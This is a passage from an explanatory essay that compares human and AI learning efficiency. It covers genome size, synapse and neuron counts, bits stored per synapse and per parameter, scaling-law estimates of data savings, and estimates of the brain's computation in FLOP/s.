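| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the hidden surfaces, but no two ladders or platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
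| As with the plain blocks, but decoys hide which blocks matter | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All cues about objects, surfaces and similarity removed | 20 | 40 |

In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The 20-minute average may be too low, because many players gave up and the time limit was 30 minutes.

Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a learning program on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about 4 million with either. The program therefore needed about 1,300 times as many as people did with the normal graphics and 600 times as many with the unfamiliar ones.

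The program could not solve the larger game, so there is no direct ratio for the hardest version. If removing all the cues slowed people down 11-fold in the small game too, the ratio would fall from 1,300 to about 120. On this rough estimate, knowledge of what things look like accounts for one of the three orders of magnitude. Earlier learning, rather than a better way of learning, also accounts for part of the other two, because even the hardest version in the table kept normal gravity and controls, and players still knew what a game was. The program also used an algorithm from 2017, and EfficientZero V2 shows how much such programs have improved since.

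### Evolution and the size of the genome

One explanation for quick human learning is that most of the learning happened during evolution. On this view, the trillions of tokens a language model is trained on correspond to our evolutionary history, and a newborn is like a model that has already finished its initial training.

Patel replies that the genome is too small. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, with 1 to 2 percent coding for proteins, whereas the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. The size is wrong by a factor of four. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits:

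3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 0.75 × 10⁹ bytes

That is 0.75 gigabytes. A text file that uses one byte per letter would take 3 gigabytes, which may be where the figure came from. The correction strengthens his argument, because it makes the genome even smaller relative to a trained network. At one byte per parameter, the 5 trillion parameters he assumes for a frontier model take up 5 terabytes, nearly 7,000 times the size of the genome. The genome is too small to contain a trained network of that size, and only part of it concerns the brain.

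But the size of the genome limits only how much information parents can pass on, not how much searching it took to find that information. A 20-digit safe combination takes only 66 bits to write down, yet someone guessing at random would need around 10²⁰ attempts to find it. Similarly, evolution could have tested an enormous number of variations and kept a short description of a brain that learns well.

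Patel accepts something like this, suggesting that evolution found good settings for learning and good loss functions (the measures of error or success that a learner tries to improve), while each person still acquires the equivalent of trained parameters during life. The LessWrong post gives an example of how much a compact ingredient can do. Ordinary learning programs had failed at Atari games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Agent57, which also rewarded itself for reaching new situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set.

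Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that learning methods transfer much better than trained networks. A network trained on chess is of little use for Go, but the method used to train it works for both games. The way humans learn evolved among hunters, yet people can use it to learn string theory, which would be surprising if evolution had mainly supplied ready-made knowledge.

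The last row of the driving table is therefore a poor measure of what a teenager starts with. It counts 4.4 trillion hours of ancestral life, but the teenager inherits at most 0.75 gigabytes of information from them. A comparison that includes evolution's search should also include the search for machine learning methods, which are also short descriptions that took a long time to find. The machine's total would then include several decades of researchers' experiments.

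### Unequal starts, small models and missing methods

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the apparent gap comes from unequal starting points, the small size of deployed models and the absence of model-based learning, in which a system such as EfficientZero V2 practises on its own predictions. It concludes that deep learning is not missing any major ingredient, and that further gains in sample efficiency will mostly require extra computation.

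The premise about starting points has the best support. The driving table and the experiment by Dubey and colleagues both show that differences in starting point can account for one or more orders of magnitude, and Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of practice with all of Waymo's data is unfair.

The argument from size is weaker. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters of 4 bits each. The post compares this with the much larger number of synapses in a brain, and points out that smaller models need more data to reach the same performance. But the limit applies only to the model in the car. Waymo trains large models in data centres and uses them to teach the smaller ones on board. If memory in the car were the main problem, the large models should learn from far fewer miles, and the post gives no example of one that does. Baniodeh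 and colleagues found that for the same training compute, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suspect that models need a lot of driving data because unusual situations are rare in it, which a bigger computer in the car would not change.

Model-based learning reduces the data needed to learn games. Besides EfficientZero V2, the post describes Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. It did better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. But the post also says that Waymo and Tesla already train their cars in learned simulations, so a lack of model-based learning can't explain the gap in driving.

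It could still explain part of the gap for language models, which rarely learn this way. The post reports only modest gains so far for training on text. Training on the same text four times is almost as good as having four times as much text. Another method, generating new documents from related pairs in the corpus, achieves up to 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much text would bring. By comparison, a frontier model gets over 100,000 times as much text as a person.

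To remove the human learner's head start, Byrnes proposes a test in which any known general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing algorithm would learn to drive this way. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, since it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

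The post agrees that some ideas are missing, especially for learning that carries over to new situations, but doubts that the method would be easier, partly because the resulting model might not fit in a car. It separately gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times the practice that Byrnes allows but only about a fifth of the waking hours a 16-year-old has lived through. Such a system would therefore need less total experience than a person but far more practice, so its success would not show whether general experience can replace practice, which is Byrnes's question.

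Nobody appears to have run Byrnes's test at full scale, so his evidence is that companies have chosen harder methods. Their choice suggests fairly strongly that no cheap algorithm of this kind exists today, but it doesn't show how difficult one would be to find.

Patel writes that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, even for models that have finished their initial training. He also notes that people learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while robots still can't do complex, open-ended work after millions of hours of demonstrations. If a learner's starting point fully explained how many examples it needs, a model trained on most of the internet should need very few.

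This is the most serious difficulty for the LessWrong post, but Patel gives no measured ratio. The number of experts a company hires also depends on how much it wants the model to do. It may want the model to handle nearly every version of a task for millions of customers, which is more than it would ask of one new employee.

Models can also learn from a prompt, the text a user gives them, without any change to their parameters. According to the post, a frontier model can often use a new notation after one example, or unfamiliar software after reading the documentation once. For small skills like these, Patel's claim is too strong, because the model needs about as few examples as a programmer would.

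Forethought agrees that learning within a prompt is already much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, but says it still has major weaknesses. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most of them, from millions of articles, discussions and programs, and would understand it less well from the original paper alone. Forethought therefore expects models to have trouble with techniques that AI systems invent themselves, because no such body of writing will exist. A human researcher would have to learn those techniques from the same few papers, so learning them would be a fairer test of sample efficiency than learning to drive.

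## Synapses and parameters

People may also need so few examples because the brain is a far larger network than any language model. Writers usually put the brain at about 10¹⁴ synapses and the largest models at 10¹² to 10¹³ parameters, which makes the brain 10 to 100 times larger. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Patel assumes about 5 trillion for a frontier model in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, but most leading companies keep their models' sizes secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes how to infer a closed model's size from the facts it can recall, but published estimates of the conversion rate range from 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter.

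### Opposite conclusions from one ratio

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the brain has 100 trillion connections, while large language models have at most a trillion. Yet he said GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person. He concluded that models may have a better learning algorithm than the brain.

Others use the same ratio to explain why people learn from so little data. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern proposes that brains generalise well because they have far more connections than their data seems to require, though he rates the hypothesis "unlikely". Patel rejects a simpler version, that models 10 to 100 times larger would learn as efficiently as people.

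Hinton divides what a learner knows by its number of connections, while the other side divides it by the amount of data. In 2014 Hinton pointed out that a person has about 10¹⁴ synapses but lives for only about 10⁹ seconds, which is 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. DeepSeek's model, by contrast, has about 20 training tokens for every parameter. A model with that ratio has to store a lot in each parameter, while a person has plenty of connections but has to learn a lot from each experience, and each could be good at its own task.

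Hinton's inference also assumes that people had the chance to learn as much as the model did. Someone who has heard and read 400 million words cannot know most of what is in 25 trillion words, however good their learning algorithm is. Much of the brain also deals with sight and movement, which don't count as knowledge in a conversation with GPT-4.

### How researchers count synapses

One way to estimate the number of synapses in a human brain is to count them in small samples of tissue and multiply the density by the volume. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) used this method on the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, in five young men. The researchers divided it into four regions, estimated the volume of each and counted synapses in samples under an electron microscope. The average total was 164 trillion, with a standard deviation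 of 17 percent between brains. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives a similar total of 150 trillion.

Other studies report quite different densities. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) found about 150 million synapses in a cubic millimetre that surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* lists two to five times that density, depending on the cortical area and layer. The simulation in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes a value within this range for the whole cortex. The highest adult figure comes from *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979), which examined one layer of one region. The table multiplies each density by a neocortical volume of about 500,000 cubic millimetres.

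| Source | Synapses per cubic millimetre | Total for the neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues | 150 million | 75 trillion |
| *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* | 330 million (from the total) | 164 trillion |
| *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* | 350–760 million | 175–380 trillion |
| *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* | 660 million | 330 trillion |
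| *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* | 1.1 billion | 550 trillion |

The highest total is about seven times the lowest. The 2001 estimate deserves the most weight because it uses samples from all four regions and volumes measured in the same brains. The other estimates in the table apply a density from a small part of the cortex to the whole cortex.

The other method multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* quotes 20 billion neocortical neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 140 trillion. This agrees with the first method but is a weak check on it, because 7,000 is roughly the measured total divided by the number of neurons. The same entry gives a density of a trillion synapses per cubic centimetre, which would imply a neocortex of 150 cubic centimetres, less than a third of its real volume.

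It is easy to miscount synapses when multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* notes that one pyramidal neuron, the main type of cell in the cortex, can form about 30,000 synapses. If all 16 billion neurons that the paper gives for the cortex formed that many, the product would be 480 trillion. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product because every synapse joins two neurons. Halving is correct if the figure per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, but wrong if it includes only incoming ones.

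AI Impacts, a research group that collects figures for AI forecasting, estimates that the whole brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. It traces the common range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ to a website that gives no source. It also suspects an error in Wikipedia's figure of 700 trillion, which comes from multiplying 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each. 7,000 is the average for the neocortex, but most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few incoming synapses.

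### The 86 billion neurons

The standard figure for the number of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion. It is the average from a 2009 study in which a team dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension, stained the cell nuclei and counted those that belonged to neurons. Before that, scientists had for years repeated a figure of 100 billion without a study to support it.

Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it rests on four brains, all from men. Their counts had a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. For so small a sample, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

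3.182 × 8.1 ÷ √4 ≈ 13 billion,

so the average for men could lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he found used the same method on five older women and got an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. Differences in age, sex or laboratory procedure might explain the discrepancy, but nine brains are too few to tell.

In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) defends the figure and stresses how hard it is to study human brains after death, though he too recommends using the figure cautiously. According to the blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), another neuroscientist, Christopher von Bartheld, replied that people's brains naturally differ and that rough averages are still useful.

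This dispute hardly affects the comparison with parameters. Replacing 86 billion neurons with 67 billion lowers a synapse estimate based on neuron count by 22 percent, and the density method does not use neuron count. Neuron counts vary more than this between people. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reports between 14.7 and 32 billion neurons in the neocortex alone. People differ from one another in sample efficiency far less than they differ from models.

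### Change with age

A newborn's synaptic density is already in the adult range. According to *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979), it rises to about 50 percent above the adult average at age one or two, falls until age 16, and then stays constant until a person's early seventies. The review *Keeping synapses in shape* says that half of all synapses disappear in the two decades after age two. The 1979 measurements imply a smaller loss, about a third, as density falls from 150 to 100 percent of the adult average. The brain also grows over those years, so the total number of synapses would fall by even less. Regions other than the frontal cortex may lose more.

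Toddlers therefore have somewhat more synapses to learn with than the adult count suggests, but a factor of 1.5 or 2 matters little here. A more important difference is that brains learn partly by forming and removing connections, while a language model usually keeps the same set of parameters throughout training.

### Is one synapse worth one parameter?

In most artificial networks, a unit multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. If a neuron did the same, each synapse would correspond to one parameter. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how far a neuron departs from this in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They fed random patterns of incoming spikes to a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its output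 to the millisecond. A good match required a network of five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors, which allow nearby inputs to reinforce one another, from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Their result is good evidence that one neuron can do more than a weighted sum. Some writers therefore treat each neuron as a small deep network, which would raise the brain's equivalent size well above 10¹⁴ parameters. But the artificial network had to copy everything the simulated cell did, whether or not a brain makes use of it. Byrnes illustrates this objection with a transistor, whose physics engineers need a 22-parameter model to describe, but which a computer uses only as an on/off switch. Beniaguev and his colleagues also did not measure how many biological neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network, and that number could be large too.

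Byrnes thinks the synapse count is more likely to overstate the brain's equivalent parameter count, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Perhaps ten neighbouring synapses have to act together to have any effect, and the brain may need a copy of the same information in each place that uses it, whereas a computer could look up a single copy. He guesses that 10¹⁴ synapses are equivalent to 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, fewer than DeepSeek's model has. Whether the brain or the model is larger, and by how much, therefore depends on how many parameters correspond to a synapse, which nobody has measured.

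### Bits per synapse and bits per parameter

Storage seems to offer a way to compare synapses and parameters, because both can be measured in bits. The usual figures are 4.7 bits per synapse and 3.6 bits per parameter, which look close enough to treat one synapse as equal to one parameter.

The figure for synapses comes from a 2015 study by Thomas Bartol and colleagues of tissue from a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory:

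1. They reconstructed the tissue in three dimensions from electron microscope images.
2. They looked for places where one neuron's outgoing fibre formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses had received the same signals, so they should have the same strength.
3. They compared the sizes within each pair, since larger synapses are generally stronger. The sizes typically differed by only about 8 percent.
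4. Sizes across the tissue varied by a factor of about 60. With so little random variation, this range has room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, and log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

In 2024, members of the same group reanalysed such data with a different method and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits. An earlier study in another part of the hippocampus found 2.7 bits, which rose to 3.7 after strong stimulation.

The figure for parameters comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since log₂ 2,048 = 11, each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, with no patterns to help a model predict it. If a trained model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, it must have memorised the other 604. The team added sequences until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising, then divided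 that total by the number of parameters.

For models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the result was about 3.6 bits. Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits at 16 bits of storage per parameter. Doubling the storage to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. (One caption gives a model with 6.86 million parameters a capacity of 23.9 megabytes. That would be 28 bits per parameter, more than the 16 available, so the unit must be megabits.)

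The number varies between neural networks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated this type of test with another family of models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model. An earlier study that used invented facts instead of random tokens also found about 2 bits. All these results are better read as lower limits, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

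The similarity between 4.7 bits per synapse and 3.6 bits per parameter therefore means little, and the two numbers also measure different things. Bartol and colleagues measured how finely a synapse's strength can be set. The corresponding number for a parameter is closer to its 16 bits of storage. Morris and colleagues measured how much training data a model can reproduce. By that measure, a person with perfect recall who took in Zheng and Meister's ten bits per second would reach about 0.00001 bits per synapse by the age of 12. This estimate leaves out unconscious learning, but it is more than five orders of magnitude below 3.6.

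A brain may store information in its pattern of connections as well as in the strength of its synapses. If a neuron could connect to any 7,000 of 100,000 nearby neurons, the pattern would add about 5 bits per synapse. It is unclear how much of this pattern is learned.

### How much data a larger model could save

Patel's argument against the brain-size explanation avoids the question of what a synapse is worth, because it allows the model to be infinitely large. It relies on a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one in 2022, in the paper that introduced Chinchilla:

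L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Patel gives the result as a factor of about 10 but doesn't show the derivation. It goes as follows.

1. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. On a fixed budget, a model that is 1 percent larger has to train on about 1 percent less data. This lowers the size penalty by α percent and raises the data penalty by β percent. The best split of the budget, called compute-optimal, is the point at which these changes cancel: α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
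2. At that point the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty, so the two together are (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. An infinitely large model has no size penalty. It can therefore reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data D′, for which B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
4. Solving for the saving gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Hoffmann and colleagues published exponents of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found a mistake in the fit and corrected the exponents to about 0.35 and 0.37. A finite increase in size saves less, as the table shows.

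| Increase in parameters | Data saved, original exponents | Data saved, corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 100 times | 6.0-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 1,000 times | 7.3-fold | 6.2-fold |
| Unlimited | 8.5-fold | 7.0-fold |

More than half of the possible saving comes from the first 20-fold increase in parameters, which is the ratio of 100 trillion synapses to the 5 trillion parameters that Patel assumes. After that, the model has too little data for additional parameters to help much.

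Patel adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result. This is true of the data exponent β, because the saving cannot exceed e^(1/α), about 17-fold for α = 0.35, however small β becomes. A 1,000-fold saving would require α below 0.145, less than half the fitted value.

His assumption that the model is compute-optimal matters more. Companies often train smaller models on more text than this rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model has a larger size penalty, so it gains more from growing. Under the corrected law, growing could reduce the text DeepSeek's model needs about 8-fold if its size is 1.6 trillion parameters, but nearly 80-fold if only the 49 billion active ones count. The original constants give about 4-fold and 23-fold. The right figure is uncertain because neither law was designed for models that leave most of their parameters idle.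 Still, all four estimates are far below the ratio of several hundred thousand between DeepSeek's corpus and a child's words.

Patel's figure of 200 million words for a person's supply of language is about 260 million tokens. Under the corrected law, an infinitely large model trained on that many tokens would predict text only as well as a compute-optimal model with about 70 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 has, trained on about 1.9 billion tokens.

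### Whether the law holds for a network the size of a brain

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models with up to 16 billion parameters, so a network of 10¹⁴ parameters is more than 6,000 times larger than anything they tested. They also used at least 5 billion tokens, about 20 times as much text as the person in the last calculation encounters. The brain-size explanation would still fail if the size exponent were moderately wrong, because the size penalty can't fall below zero. It could work only if the two penalties interact, so that a much larger network learns more from each token. The formula excludes such an interaction by adding the penalties separately, and experiments on smaller models cannot show whether the penalties remain separate at 10¹⁴ parameters.

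The law also describes a single pass through the data. Repeating a text four times gives a nearly fourfold gain. If that multiplied fully with the 7-fold saving from unlimited size, the total would be about 28-fold. People may gain more than this by going over their memories, but that advantage would come from how they learn rather than from how many synapses they have.

Finally, the exponents apply to one way of training. Gwern hypothesises that a different one would make size far more useful: very large networks, small and carefully filtered datasets, and much bigger adjustments to the parameters at each step. He expects such a network to perform poorly for most of its training and then settle into a solution that generalises well. By contrast, Morris and colleagues found that models trained on text in the ordinary way memorised individual passages while they had room, and began to generalise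 only once the data exceeded their capacity. A brain has vastly more synapses than it would need to store every word it hears, so under ordinary training one would expect it to memorise, yet people forget most sentences and keep the grammar. Gwern suggests testing his idea by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps. Success would support the brain-size explanation, but only in combination with a new training method. That is close to Patel's conclusion that people are on a different scaling curve.

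Patel's calculation also holds the loss constant, but people do not reach the loss of a frontier model. Language models were already better than people at predicting the next token by 2022. An infinitely large model trained on a person's 200 million words would still predict text badly by current standards, but so do people, and they can still hold a conversation and learn a trade. The scaling law is therefore strong evidence that larger models could not match today's performance with a thousandth of the data. It is weaker evidence about how much the brain's size contributes to the things people do well, which the law does not measure.

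## The brain's operations per second and its energy use

Two networks with the same number of connections can work at very different speeds. Writers usually express the brain's speed in FLOP/s. Their estimates range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³, mostly because the writers are answering different questions.

### Four meanings of "brain FLOP/s"

| Meaning | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | An amount of computing power that would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software |
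| Minimum | The smallest amount with which any possible program could do those tasks |
| Simulation | The amount it takes to imitate the brain's biology at a chosen level of detail |
| Performed | The number of operations the brain itself carries out |

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the brain at tasks such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. He compares his approach to planning a bridge when the only example is an old one nearby. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

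It is unclear what it would mean for a brain to perform a given number of FLOP/s, because neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers as a chip does. People still often quote Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the brain's actual output, for example when they calculate the brain's energy use per operation.

The minimum computing speed needed to match the brain is unknown, and for many tasks it is probably lower than Carlsmith's estimate. A copy of DeepSeek's larger model that writes 50 tokens a second needs about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, half the lowest figure in his main range. The model can write programs and solve mathematics problems, but it can't do everything a brain can, so this comparison doesn't establish the minimum for a whole brain.

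The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends almost entirely on the level of detail. Carlsmith cites 2008 estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons, 10¹⁸ for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10²⁵ for the chemistry inside cells and 10⁴³ for the random behaviour of single molecules.

Simulating a system can take far more computation than the system itself performs. The V100, a chip for training neural networks, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might estimate that simulating it takes one FLOP per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times less.

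### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith uses four methods and gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method. It estimates how much computation it would take to imitate the signals that brain cells send each other:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses per second

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

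The best count of synapses in the neocortex is 164 trillion, so the lower part of his range for synapses is more likely than the upper.

His firing rate is lower than in many earlier estimates, some of which used about 100 spikes per second. He relies mainly on Lennie's 2003 calculation of how much energy spikes use. It gave an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, or 0.94 with inputs that all tend to underestimate the energy each spike uses. At 1.8 spikes per second, neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 they would use more than the whole body. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Shoham and colleagues warned in 2005 that recordings may miss large numbers of nearly silent neurons. One estimate is that these make up over 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex.

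The low figure of one FLOP per spike allows for a single addition, which changes the receiving neuron's voltage according to the strength of the synapse. The high figure of 100 allows for the 40 FLOP that a model by Sarpeshkar uses to calculate how the effect of a spike rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, plus a margin for anything that model misses.

A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. This can cost as much as the synapses, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons, because many models update every neuron at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith compares several such models, here for 10¹¹ neurons:

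| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network | 1 | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through the cell's membrane | 120 | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network that imitates a detailed simulation of a neuron | 2 × 10⁷ | 1,000 | 2 × 10²¹ |

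Carlsmith uses the top three rows as his low, middle and high values. The last row describes the network that Beniaguev, Segev and London trained to copy a simulated rat neuron. Carlsmith considers it a possible sign of hidden complexity but gives it little weight, partly because a smaller network might copy the neuron equally well.

Learning adds little to the brain's computation if existing models are a good guide. Rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of its two neurons need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Several experts whom Carlsmith consulted thought that learning would roughly double the compute a fixed network needs, as it does with backpropagation, which works backwards through a network to correct its errors. By the rule of thumb for language models, training takes three times as much compute per token as running the model. A more elaborate model by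 Benna and Fusi, which protects old memories from new ones, might need 2 to 30 times as much compute as a fixed synapse. Nobody knows which of these methods, if any, the brain uses.

Carlsmith doesn't raise his estimate to account for other kinds of signal, such as chemicals that spread between cells or electric fields, because most of them are slow, imprecise or less clearly relevant to the brain's tasks. He also doubts that the brain's non-neuronal cells do most of its computing. Zhu and colleagues estimated in 2012 that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron.

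### The least certain input

The middle of Carlsmith's range, on a logarithmic scale, is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. His ranges for the number of synapses and the firing rate each span a factor of 10, while the range for FLOP per spike spans a factor of 100. If the ends of each range lie one typical error from its middle, and the errors are independent, the typical error of the product is

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.2 orders of magnitude,

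or a factor of about 17. Perfect knowledge of the synapses and the firing rate would reduce this only to 10. Perfect knowledge of the FLOP per spike would reduce it to about 5.

FLOP per spike is also the only one of the three quantities that researchers cannot measure directly. They can count synapses under a microscope and record spikes with electrodes, but no instrument can measure how much of a synapse's activity a program would have to copy. The range of 1 to 100 covers models that Carlsmith finds plausible, but the right value could be well outside it.

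Much of the dispute is about dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input, which can combine signals before they reach the cell body. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a limit on how much computation this could take. Because dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron cannot have more places where signals combine than it has inputs.

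Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and converting the sum into an output takes 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches first process 100 inputs each in the same way, the total rises to 1,120. Even with a separate branch for every input, the total would be 12,010, or about 12 times the original.

However, this comparison starts from a model that uses a FLOP for every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's main estimate counts only the spikes. If 1,000 inputs each spike once per second, about one spike arrives per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to process. If 100 dendritic branches each needed 10 FLOP every millisecond, the total would rise about 1,000-fold. Dendrites could therefore greatly increase an estimate that counts only spikes, even though they add little to one that counts every input at every time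 step.

The same choice affects the estimate for synapses. Updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses 1,000 times a second takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith assumes a program can skip a synapse while it is inactive. That seems reasonable for passing on signals but is less certain for learning, since chemical changes in a synapse may continue between spikes.

The whole range could also be too high. Wärnberg and Kumar suggested in 2017 that about ten variables capture the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. The brain may use many unreliable cells to represent one quantity, which a digital computer could store as a single number. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower estimate more convincing than those for a higher one, though he notes that showing an amount is enough is generally easier than showing it is necessary.

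### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

Another approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, at least roughly. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina. He assumed that it detects edges and motion, and that each detection takes about 100 calculations, as in his work on robot vision:

10⁶ optic nerve fibres × 100 calculations × 10 detections per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

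The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Scaling the retina's calculations per second by neuron count gives 10¹² to 10¹³ for the brain, and scaling by synapse count gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Scaling by mass or volume gives values in between.

Moravec's figure for the retina is probably too low, because the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells need much more computation. Carlsmith estimates about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell for a network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues and 10⁸ for one by Batty and colleagues. Multiplying these by a million retinal cells and the same scaling factors gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

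These results depend heavily on how many cells can share a network. Carlsmith's figure of 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell assumes that one network serves 2,500 cells, although experiments typically involved only 5 to 15. With so few cells per network, each cell would require about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, which would raise the estimate for the brain 200-fold. Carlsmith regards the networks as only weak evidence for a higher requirement, since they may use far more computation than the retina's task requires.

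For the visual cortex, he starts with EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. It uses 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. His middle estimate then proceeds as follows:

1. Full human ability at this task might take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s.
2. The visual cortex contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, and might devote 1 percent of its capacity to the task. That is 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain.
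3. Dividing 10¹² by these shares gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain.

Using other guesses in the first two steps gives results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. This is nearly the same range as for the mechanistic method, but Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up", so the agreement is weak evidence for either estimate. People also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, including particular ones such as their own mug, and the visual cortex takes part in movement and prediction.

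### The heat limit on erasing information

A third method looks for an upper limit in physics. According to a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is

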